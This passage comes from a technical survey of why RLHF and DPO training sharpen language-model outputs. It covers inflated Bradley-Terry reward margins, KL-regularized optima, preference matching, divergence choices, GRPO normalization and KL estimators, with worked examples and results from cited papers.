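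Suppose ten prompts ask for slightly different bear stories. Each prompt has a gentle story and a comic one, and a single annotator labels each pair. Six annotators choose the gentle story and four choose the comic one. Each pair has only one label, so on its own it looks unanimous. But if the network represents all ten pairs in the same way, it must give them the same margin. The loss is then lowest at a margin of 0.41, as it would be if ten people had labelled a single pair and split six to four.

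Conflicting labels can keep scores finite even when no pair is labeled more than once. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. More generally, the best-fitting scores are finite if, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that beats one in the other group.

Finite margins may still be wrong, because shared parameters force a compromise between pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which a policy with one parameter chooses among three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO makes the best response the most likely, at 48%. But with 50 comparisons between the other two responses and only five of each remaining pair, it makes the best response the least likely, at 21%. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort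 Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different distortion in a model that predicts the results of a robot's actions, where the loss was lowest in the wrong place.

Pooling also weakens when a network can distinguish similar pairs. The ten bear stories differ in wording, and a large enough network can use those differences to fit all ten labels separately. Fisch and colleagues argue that this is realistic because preference datasets have one or a few labels per pair, while policies can have billions of parameters, far more than there are examples.

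Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence from real networks. They relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons using a large reward model, so that they knew the true preference probabilities. They then trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Under the ordinary logistic loss, the models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. This would be expected if the models had started to fit individual labels, though it isn't a direct measure of how large the margins became.

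Shared weights can even spread inflation to pairs on which people have only mild preferences. Suppose a dataset has many comparisons between polite and rude answers, and annotators always choose the polite one. No label conflicts with a larger weight on politeness, so training keeps increasing it. If this produces a margin of 6.9 between polite and rude answers, two acceptable stories that differ a tenth as much in politeness, which people might not even notice, will differ by 0.69 in reward if they are otherwise equal. That implies a 67 to 33 preference, and at β = 0.1 it makes the politer story about 1,000 times as likely as the other when the reference policy gives them equal probability.

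Some data-cleaning methods remove the conflicts that pooling depends on. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one in 20% to 30% of the pairs in popular preference datasets. The paper filters out such pairs, partly because inconsistent preferences can make DPO overfit and become unstable.

After filtering, though, every remaining pair agrees with a single scoring function. Any model that can reproduce that function can keep lowering its loss by scaling up the scores. Some of the discarded labels were probably mistakes, but others may have reflected real minority preferences. Removing that second group makes the margins less accurate, even if it improves the rankings.

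### Why some margins grow faster than others

Two pairs of responses can end up with very different margins even with the same labels and the same amount of training. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the distance between the representations of the two responses in a pair, which are the lists of features the network computes just before scoring them.

If the score is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −σ(−Δ) times the difference between the two feature vectors. Its length is therefore

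σ(−Δ) × D,

where D is the distance between the representations. The first factor measures how far the model is from predicting the label with certainty. The second has nothing to do with the label. Two pairs with the same margin can produce updates of very different sizes, simply because one pair's responses are farther apart.

One step changes the weights in proportion to the distance D, so it changes the pair's margin in proportion to D². For a pair trained on its own with fixed features, D²t therefore replaces t in the earlier calculation, and the margin is eventually about log(D²t). Doubling D adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the margin. At β = 0.1, this increase multiplies the odds in the optimal policy by 4^10, or about a million.

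The formula for the update is exact only for the final layer. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound under a smoothness assumption and test the relationship empirically. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradients were larger when the representations were farther apart. Distance at the final layer also correlated with how sensitive the whole network was to a pair. The correlation was 0.93 for one model, and for another it rose from 0.68 to 0.93 after some training.

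The distance between two responses doesn't reliably reflect how much people care about the difference. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. Many of these pairs contain a correct program and a nearly identical one with a fatal error. Chat and safety pairs were much farther apart. A gentle bear story and a comic one would probably be far apart too, so a mild preference between them could produce a large margin sooner than a strong preference between two programs.

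Xie and colleagues worry mainly about the close pairs, which receive too little training to correct their rankings. When they reduced the influence of distance on the updates, one model's accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 75.4% to 80.7%. This supports their account of the updates, but they measured only rankings, not whether distant pairs had overconfident margins. The distances also shifted considerably during training, so log(D²t) is only a rough guide to a real network. If the same pattern holds for the margins, some will be far more inflated than others.

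## The view that the policy objective sharpens even accurate rewards

On the second view, a better reward model would not solve the whole problem, because the policy objective sharpens even accurate rewards. If a reward model has learned a 60 to 40 preference exactly, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still writes the preferred bear story 98% of the time.

A more accurate reward can even make the policy narrower. Suppose an undertrained reward model implies a preference of only 52 to 48 for the gentle story. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces that story 69% of the time. Correcting the margin to match the true 60 to 40 split raises this to 98%.

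### Where the optimum puts its probability

Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They consider the policy that training would produce if it succeeded completely, with unlimited computing power and good data. In one example, the reference policy produces two responses equally often, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.001. The optimal policy makes the higher-reward response e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other.

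Under Bradley-Terry, a margin of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of 52.5% to 47.5%, which a poll of 1,000 people would more often than not fail to distinguish from an even split. The value of β is also realistic, since Bai and colleagues used 0.001 with preference scores as the reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability of 10^−43 is effectively zero. A system writing a billion responses a second since the Big Bang would have produced only about 4 × 10^26, and a response that unlikely would almost certainly not be among them.

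GX-Chen and colleagues also checked the formula in a small simulation, training a policy that was a distribution over 100 tokens for 3,000 steps. When β was low, the policy collapsed onto the token with the highest reward. Raising β made it cover the good tokens better, though not perfectly, but also gave more probability to the bad ones.

Researchers who share this view disagree about which part of the objective causes the sharpening. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term, because maximizing expected reward pushes the policy towards a single outcome and the KL penalty only counteracts this. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) attribute it to the KL penalty, because its one coefficient controls both how varied the policy is and how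 closely it follows the reference policy. The two accounts agree on the optimum but suggest different fixes.

### Choosing between two good responses

The reference policy rarely gives two good responses the same probability. In another example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one response has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, while another has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. The reference policy is therefore 6.7 times as likely to produce the response with the lower reward.

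The optimal policy gives the two responses equal probability when the reward margin divided by β equals the logarithm of the reference odds, which happens at β = 0.25 / 1.9, or about 0.132. At β = 0.15 the policy still favours the more familiar response by 1.3 to 1, and at β = 0.1 it favours the better one by 1.8 to 1. At β = 0.01, the odds for the better response are about 11 billion to one.

So β is not a simple control for variety. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.132 brings the two responses' probabilities closer together, but lowering it further moves them apart again. The β that makes two responses equally likely also differs from pair to pair. If the better response had a reward of 0.8 instead of 1, the two would be equally likely at β = 0.026, and at 0.132 the familiar one would be 4.6 times as likely. If one response has both the lower reward and the lower reference probability, no β makes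 them equally likely.

If two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the same odds between them as the reference policy at every β. When GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small language model equally for writing 1 or 2, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one answer.

They found much less narrowing in their test with a learned reward model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on user prompts with GRPO and RLOO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms. On a test of creative questions, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after RLOO, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. These policies evidently stopped well short of extreme concentration, though the optimum may be that concentrated.

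### A penalty that matches people's preferences

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues, proposes that the policy should generate each response with probability proportional to exp(r), so that the odds between any two responses equal people's preference odds. The paper calls this preference matching. Even with a perfect reward model, ordinary RLHF achieves this only when β is 1 and the reference policy is uniform over all valid responses.

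The second condition matters as much as the first. Suppose β is 1 and six in ten people prefer the gentle story, but the reference policy writes the comic one 80% of the time. The optimal policy then writes the gentle story only 27% of the time. If the reference policy writes the comic story 99% of the time, the gentle story's share rises only from 1% to 1.5%. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse, and in this example it suppresses the story that most people prefer.

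To remove both sources of bias, they look for a bonus R that depends on a response's probability under the policy and makes the matching policy optimal. The objective is then

Σ π(y) [r(y) + R(π(y))].

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. The quantity r + R(π) + πR′(π), where R′ is the slope of R, must therefore be the same for every response. In a matching policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

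R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left-hand side is the derivative of πR(π), so integrating and then dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two constants add the same amount to every policy's objective, so they don't affect which policy is optimal. The remaining term is −log π, whose average is the policy's entropy. The bonus must therefore be entropy with a weight of exactly 1, and the reference policy drops out of the objective. For the two bear stories, the optimum is 60 to 40 for any reference policy.

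### Entropy without a reference policy

In practice, dropping the reference policy can ruin the text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was about 7 after ordinary RLHF and 2,343 with the entropy bonus. For Llama-2-7B, the two values were much closer, at 5.5 and 7.2.

One suggested explanation is the number of possible responses, nearly all of which are gibberish. Suppose one text in 10^300 makes sense. Sensible texts would then need rewards about 690 higher than those of gibberish to get half the total probability. No ordinary reward model produces such a gap, and training on people's comparisons of fluent responses would not teach it to.

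The repair is a conditional version that gives the entropy bonus where the reference probability exceeds a threshold and applies the usual KL penalty elsewhere. To measure how closely the policy matched the reward model, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and computed the KL divergence between the policy's relative preference within each pair and the reward model's, which is zero for a perfect match.

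| Model and penalty | Matching divergence | Entropy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, usual KL (β = 1) | 2.23 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional (β = 1) | 1.57 | 0.79 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, usual KL (β = 0.1) | 1.16 | 1.85 | 110 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional (β = 0.1) | 0.68 | 1.71 | 229 |

The divergence fell by 29% and 41% but remained large. A policy that always chose one response from an evenly split pair would have a divergence of 0.69, so an average of 1.57 is far from a match. The OPT result is also less relevant to people's preferences than it looks, because the experiment divided the reward scores by β before computing the target preferences. At β = 0.1, this turns a 60 to 40 preference into 98 to 2. Without this division, the divergence fell from 1.17 to 0.89.

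Measured entropy also fell, although the method is supposed to encourage variety. The responses became about twice as long, and many probably hit a length limit. If so, part of the improvement could come from comparing responses of more similar length, since differences in length are a likely cause of the lopsided odds.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus and trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10^−6, where training with the KL penalty worked well, every model overoptimized, raising its reward while its summaries got worse according to a separate AI judge. The size of the entropy bonus made no difference.

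Lower learning rates helped the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models. But the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well without the entropy bonus, so its stability did not depend on the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its starting point under any setting tried. Entropy tended to rise in the failed runs and fall in the stable ones, which suggests that the policy was increasing its bonus by moving away from good text.

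These experiments don't directly test preference matching. Çağatan and Akgün divided the bonus by the length of the response so that the policy couldn't increase it just by writing longer summaries, which meant its weight was not 1, as preference matching requires. They also judged the quality of the summaries, not their variety, and ran each setting only once. Still, the results show how important the reference policy is when the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar text.

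### Separating variety from closeness to the reference policy

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference policy but loosen its link with variety. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, where the cross-entropy measures how improbable the policy's responses are under the reference policy. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy a weight α and the cross-entropy a weight β. The optimal policy becomes

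π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α).

Ordinary RLHF sets α = β, and the entropy-only method sets α = 1 and β = 0. If the reference policy writes two stories equally often, setting α to 1 restores a 60 to 40 split between them, even if β is 0.1.

A drawback is that, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula uses only the tenth root of the reference probabilities. A garbled text that was a million times less likely than a good one under the reference policy becomes only four times less likely, apart from any difference in reward. Raising β to 1 would restore the reference policy's full influence, but the objective would then be ordinary RLHF at β = 1, in which the reward has much less effect.

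Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's preference data, holding β at 0.1 and varying α, and found that intermediate values of α worked best. They compared their method with DPO sampled at higher temperatures, the usual way to get more varied text. Their method gave a better trade-off on all nine combinations of quality and variety measures. Quality eventually fell as α rose, but the text never became mostly nonsense, unlike text sampled at high temperatures.

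This is good evidence that the objective affects variety, because the preference data and the Bradley-Terry loss stayed the same while the penalty changed. It doesn't show that the reward margins were accurate, because the formula divides every reward by α, so a larger α would also soften inflated margins.

### Forward KL and other divergences

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the new policy's responses. Textbooks often describe it as "mode-seeking" and the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses, as "mass-covering". These descriptions suggest that switching to forward KL would be an easy remedy.

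GX-Chen and colleagues explain that the intuition can mislead because it comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If we fit a single bell curve to two peaks, it covers one peak under reverse KL and spreads across both under forward KL. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so minimizing either divergence can bring it to a target that has two. But in RLHF, changing the penalty changes the target, and the new target may also be concentrated.

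Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, derive reward gaps large enough to produce this concentration. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 1% and its reward exceeds every other response's by the same margin. For its probability to reach 99% under reverse KL, its odds must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. The margin must therefore be about 9.2β, since log 9,801 ≈ 9.2.

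Under forward KL, each response's probability is βπ_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)). Λ must exceed the rivals' reward by 99β for them to have 1% between them, and the favoured response's reward by only 0.01β for it to have 99%. The margin is the difference between these two gaps, so margin/β must be about 99.

At β = 0.1, a 71% preference is enough to give the response a 99% share under reverse KL, while forward KL requires a 99.995% preference. Forward KL's apparently large advantage depends on choosing 99% as the threshold. The next table gives the response's share at other margins.

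| Margin/β | Share under reverse KL | Share under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 7% | 51% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |
| 9.2 | 99% | 89% |
| 20 | over 99.999% | 95% |
| 99 | over 99.999% | 99% |

Forward KL shifts probability to the favoured response at smaller margins than reverse KL does, but leaves more for its rivals at large margins. The two curves cross when the favoured response has a share of about 84%. Forward KL is therefore better at preserving a small minority of other responses, but it can be worse at preserving an even mixture. At β = 0.001, a preference of only 52.5 to 47.5 is enough to raise the response from 1% to 99% under forward KL.

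The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, doesn't prevent sharpening either. Huang and colleagues prove that a margin/β of 69 is always enough to bring the response to 99%. This bound is conservative, and solving their equation for the present example gives only 2.3. Part of the difference from reverse KL comes from scale, because the Jensen-Shannon penalty is a quarter as large for small changes. Multiplying β by four to compensate brings the threshold to 9.2, the same as for reverse KL.

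Their experiments used a different kind of training, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Training narrowed the models' range of reasoning strategies, and accuracy eventually fell sharply, including in runs with KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties. These results suggest that relying on a fixed penalty is risky, but the experiments did not measure what happens to two acceptable stories under a preference reward.

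Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *The Choice of Divergence*, which also covers training with automatic checks, they argue that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL and that a well-chosen divergence can preserve diversity. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties have preserved it better. The two positions are compatible if, as the formulas predict, the alternatives help at some reward gaps and fail at larger ones.

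### How much sharpening is desirable

Defenders of the standard objective can reply that some sharpening is the purpose of training. The earlier example could include a third bear story that leaves out the seal, with people preferring the gentle story to it by 90 to 10. The reference policy would write all three stories equally often, and the reward model would be accurate.

| β | Gentle story | Comic story | Story without the seal |
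|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.7% | below 0.0001% |

At β = 1 the policy matches people's preferences, and one story in 16 ignores the request. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer, but this is such a prompt and it still has bad answers. A β of 0.3 works fairly well here because the margin between a good story and the bad one is more than five times the margin between the two good ones. Choosing β is harder when those margins are closer in size.

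Disagreement between annotators may also be noise, in which case favouring the majority removes some mistakes. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate in the data they used, much of which may be random error, and offer this as one reason their method did worse at large α.

Even when the split reflects taste, matching it does not always serve people better. If six in ten people prefer the gentle story, a policy that always writes it gives a randomly chosen person their favourite 60% of the time. A policy that matches the split gives them their favourite only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But if each person sees two independent samples, the matching policy includes their favourite 76% of the time, while the policy that always writes the gentle story still includes it only 60% of the time.

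Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where the aim is to find a correct solution. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard grade-school problems with 128 attempts per problem, their more varied model outperformed DPO by 10%, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts.

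## The view that training conditions decide more than the formula

The formula for the optimal policy describes where training would end with a fully fitted reward model, an exact KL penalty and unlimited time. On the third view, real runs stop far from that point, so how long developers train, how they normalize rewards and how their code computes the penalty matter more than the formula.

Bai and colleagues trained with β at 0.001, and the KL divergence was typically below 100. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.35, the optimal policy's divergence is 0.35² / (2β²), which equals 100 when β is about 0.025. A run that stops at 100 has therefore moved about as far from the reference policy as the optimal policy would for a β 25 times larger than the one in the code.

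### Underfitted reward models

Azar and colleagues argue that underfitted reward models are crucial for keeping the policy close to the reference policy, a protection DPO lacks. They note that earlier RLHF work also found regularizing the reward model important.

Underfitting keeps margins finite, but a small β can still turn a modest margin into a lopsided policy. If gradient descent adjusts one margin directly from a single label, the margin after a training time of t = 0.5 is about 0.24, less than the 0.41 of a 60 to 40 preference. With equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy then generates the winning story 56% of the time at β = 1 and 91% of the time at β = 0.1. Azar and colleagues also present underfitting as an observation and do not report how large the margins were.

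### What one gradient step learns

Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping early helps. Suppose every response starts with the same score. The model then predicts a 50% chance for each side of every comparison, so every label has the same influence. One step of gradient descent raises each winner's score by a fixed amount and lowers each loser's score by the same amount. Afterwards,

r(a) − r(b) = α [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)],

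where α depends on the learning rate. A response that appears in few comparisons has a small net count, so its score stays near the starting value.

In their three-armed bandit, suppose arm 1 beats arm 2 in 731 of 1,000 comparisons but loses its only comparison with arm 3. The net counts are 461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and 1 for arm 3. If α scales these counts so that arm 1 leads arm 2 by the true margin of 1, arm 1 also leads arm 3 by about 0.5, even though the only label on that pair is wrong. A fully fitted model would put arm 3 infinitely far ahead.

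Net counts are a crude substitute for preferences, though. Arms 2 and 3 are equally good, but arm 3 scores 0.5 higher because it has lost fewer comparisons. If the reference policy gives both arms equal probability, the KL-regularized policy at β = 0.1 is about 150 times as likely to choose arm 3 as arm 2. When each pair has one label and its responses appear in no other pair, every pair gets the same margin, however strongly people prefer the winner.

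Counts work better when the network treats many similar pairs alike. If it compares two kinds of story equally often, one training step gives a margin proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the share of labels favouring the first kind. Raising p from 90% to 100% then adds as much to the margin as raising it from 50% to 60%, so unanimous labels no longer imply an infinite margin.

The theorem covers a single step on a table of independent scores, but one pass through a real dataset involves many. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the one-step estimate may be far from the true reward. Even so, the overfitting they saw after one or two passes supports a short training run. They chose the version with the lowest held-out loss, which is sensible because that loss, unlike ranking accuracy, penalizes overconfidence.

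### Normalizing rewards within a group

Policy training may also change the margins. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. Dividing every reward by one constant has the same effect as changing β, but GRPO's divisor varies from prompt to prompt.

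If a group of two has scores of 3.1 and 3.0, the mean is 3.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 13 and 3 give the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the advantages for a group of two depend only on the sign of the gap.

Normalization removes inflated margins, but it also removes accurate small ones. Suppose samples are compared in groups of two, and the policy writes story A with probability p and story B otherwise. A sampled A has an advantage of +1 if the other sample is B and 0 if both are A, so its average advantage is 1 − p. For B the average is −p. Training without normalization would give the same averages if A's reward were exactly 1 higher than B's, so any margin between the two stories effectively becomes 1. With an exact KL penalty applied separately at β = 0.1, the odds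 of A to B settle at e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, whether people prefer A by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1.

Larger groups can sharpen the policy further. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with very large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. The same result applies to our two stories, because normalization removes the level and size of any two reward values. The effective margin is 1 / √(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when the stories are equally likely and about 10 when A has 99% of the probability. With very large groups and any β below about 1.5, the best policy writes only A, even if A is only slightly preferred.

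Normalization is especially harmful when the scores are noisy. If two equally good stories differ by 0.02 because of noise in the reward model, normalizing within a group of two still gives them advantages of +1 and −1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient estimates that is inversely proportional to reward variance, so prompts whose responses get similar rewards have the noisiest updates.

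The most relevant experiment uses a learned Bradley-Terry-style reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that training without dividing by the standard deviation produced more varied responses and higher win rates on two benchmarks. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference.

*AlphaBet* (2026) found a similar distortion in models that forecast real events. Normalization made their stated probabilities too extreme, while the accuracy of their top choices stayed about the same. This resembles the problem with reward margins, which can have the wrong size even when the ranking is right. However, the rewards in *AlphaBet* came from known outcomes, and the sharpening affected stated probabilities, not the variety of responses.

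Normalizing the rewards would be less harmful if developers subtracted the KL penalty from them first. Under the optimal policy, every response has the same reward after the penalty, so every advantage is zero and dividing by the standard deviation cannot change the optimum. GRPO usually normalizes the rewards without the penalty, then adds the penalty to the loss.

### The penalty in the formula and the penalty in the code

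Training code estimates the KL divergence from samples because there are too many possible responses to sum over. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators. K1 is log(π/π_ref), the term averaged in the definition of the divergence. K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. K3 is never negative and usually varies less between samples than K1.

K1 and K3 both average to the true divergence. Suppose the reference policy writes stories A and B half the time each, and the current policy writes A 80% of the time and B 20%. K1 is then 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B, while K3 is 0.095 for A and 0.58 for B. Weighted by how often the current policy writes each story, both average 0.19.

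A KL estimator with the right average can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. The table shows the result of each method for the two stories, treating each story as a single choice, with a 60 to 40 preference, β = 0.1, equal reference probabilities and no normalization.

| Estimator | Placement | Average effect | Final probability of A |
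|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The KL penalty in the formula | 98.3% |
| K1 | Loss | No penalty | 100% |
| K3 | Reward | Pushes rare responses down further | 100% |
| K3 | Loss | A forward KL penalty | 89% |

Training matches the formula only when K1 is in the reward. When K1 is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. The penalty then only adds noise, and the average update is the same as at β = 0. With K3 in the reward, story B, which is less likely, gets a larger deduction (0.58 compared with 0.09 in the example), so it becomes even rarer.

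When the K3 estimator is used in the loss, as is usual in GRPO, it acts as a forward KL penalty on each token. Combined with normalization in groups of two, it gives A about 95% of the probability at β = 0.1, whether A's margin is 0.04 or 4. The standard formula does not apply to a policy trained this way. It would give A 60% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations on mathematics problems with automatic checking, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With K3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at all four values of β. With K1 in the loss, several runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs without a penalty. The other two combinations were stable. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss, with relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on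 science questions for the Qwen model at β = 0.05.

These scores measure accuracy under verifiable rewards, so they are weak evidence about the variety of outputs from a policy trained on preferences. The gradient calculations still apply in full because they don't depend on where the reward comes from, but they assume that the policy learns from its own current samples. In large systems that train on samples from slightly older versions of the policy, none of the four combinations gives the exact gradient.

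### Why wide margins can help training

Small margins, however, make learning slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two randomly sampled responses. For two equally likely stories, a margin of 0.41 gives a variance of 0.04, and a margin of 2.2 gives 1.2.

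They prove that, with other conditions held constant, raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Shrinking every margin tenfold divides the variance by 100 and so multiplies this minimum time by 4.6. When the variance is low, the gradient is small and can only grow slowly.

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still improve a policy slowly. For a policy with a separate parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate model that improves the policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model is faster because it scores one good response much higher than the others.

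The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the training pairs in place of human judges. The experiment used six reward models. Five were Bradley-Terry models fitted to different mixtures of these pairs, and the sixth was made by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. With all scores on one scale, the sixth model had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The other five ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63.

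The perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly, even when improvement was measured by ArmoRM's scores. After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and improvement was 0.98 when improvement was measured by the training reward and 0.83 when it was measured by ArmoRM's. In the first couple of epochs, a less accurate model could work better for training than ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, the gains from less accurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

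These rewards were learned from preferences, so the results bear directly on RLHF. But they concern how fast the policy improves, and Razin and colleagues did not measure how varied its responses are. Slow learning is a drawback while the policy still leaves out the seal, but it is useful once the only remaining difference is between a gentle story and a comic one, because a small margin is then accurate. A good reward model would score good responses far above bad ones while keeping the scores of acceptable responses close together. Multiplying every score by a constant does not achieve this, and Razin and colleagues warn that inflating rewards this way can cause problems.

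*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) nevertheless cites this work as a reason to widen margins in DPO. Its method includes a loss term that penalizes pairs whose margin is below the median. On its own, this term raised length-controlled win rates against the starting model by 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points across four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In a test on one model, ranking accuracy kept rising as the term was strengthened, but win rates peaked at a moderate strength.

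The theorem gives little support for this step because it concerns a policy learning from a fixed reward model, where wider margins provide a clearer signal. The margin that Ru and colleagues widen is the log-ratio of the policy's own probabilities for two responses, so widening it is already a form of sharpening. They report no measure of variety, so we don't know how much variety, if any, was lost as win rates rose.

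### Collapse without large margins

If training conditions can protect variety, they can also destroy it when the reward margins are harmless. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* studies a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no KL penalty. The log-odds of outcome i against outcome j then change at the rate

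p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Because each outcome's probability multiplies its own update, common outcomes get larger updates.

Suppose the gentle and comic stories both have a reward of 1, and the story without the seal has a reward of 0. The policy writes the gentle story 50% of the time, the comic one 30%, and the one without the seal 20%. Its average reward is 0.8, so each good story has an advantage of 0.2. The gentle story's update is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the comic story's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The gentle story therefore becomes more likely relative to the comic one, even though the reward margin between them is zero.

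The paper overstates the case when it describes this feedback as exponential and collapse as unavoidable. As the bad story disappears, both advantages shrink towards zero and the drift slows. In this example, the odds of the gentle story to the comic one eventually grow only in proportion to the square root of training time. An exact KL penalty would also pull two equally rewarded stories back towards their reference odds.

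The experiments still show a large loss of variety. In a grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. After GRPO training, the policy went to the first destination almost every time, despite an entropy bonus. The paper also reports training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on puzzles with several valid answers, with a reward of 1 for any of them and a KL penalty. The table shows the share of valid answers that the trained model found, averaged over five runs. The second method divides each reward by the answer's frequency in the group.

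| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with frequency scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean expressions | 10% | 61% |

All valid answers had the same reward, so large margins between them cannot explain GRPO's poor coverage. But the comparison does not isolate the feedback from common answers, because frequency scaling changes both the objective and the path of training.

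*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) removes sampling noise. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy at a very small β is the reference policy with its invalid answers removed, so the formula predicts no sharpening among the valid answers. Dymetman then asks what happens if the policy cannot represent this optimum.

In his toy model, a response is three tokens long and each token has three possible values, which gives 27 sequences. The nine sequences whose first and last tokens match are valid. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token cannot depend directly on the first. The easiest way for it to produce valid sequences reliably is to repeat one token.

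Training concentrated the probability on a few sequences. At β = 0.2, three repeated-token sequences had 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1 a single sequence had 97%. The effective number of sequences fell from about 22 near the reference policy to 1.04 at β = 0.01, while the ideal optimum has about 7. Dymetman presents the general argument for this concentration as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, because it assumes that it is easier for language models to memorize a few valid answers than to cover all of them.

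A policy can also collapse when it is able to represent the optimum. Dymetman gave the policy enough memory to represent the optimum exactly, but it still collapsed at small β when trained by gradient ascent from the reference policy. The early push towards validity made the policy nearly deterministic before it could approach the optimum. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depended on the optimization path as well as the objective.

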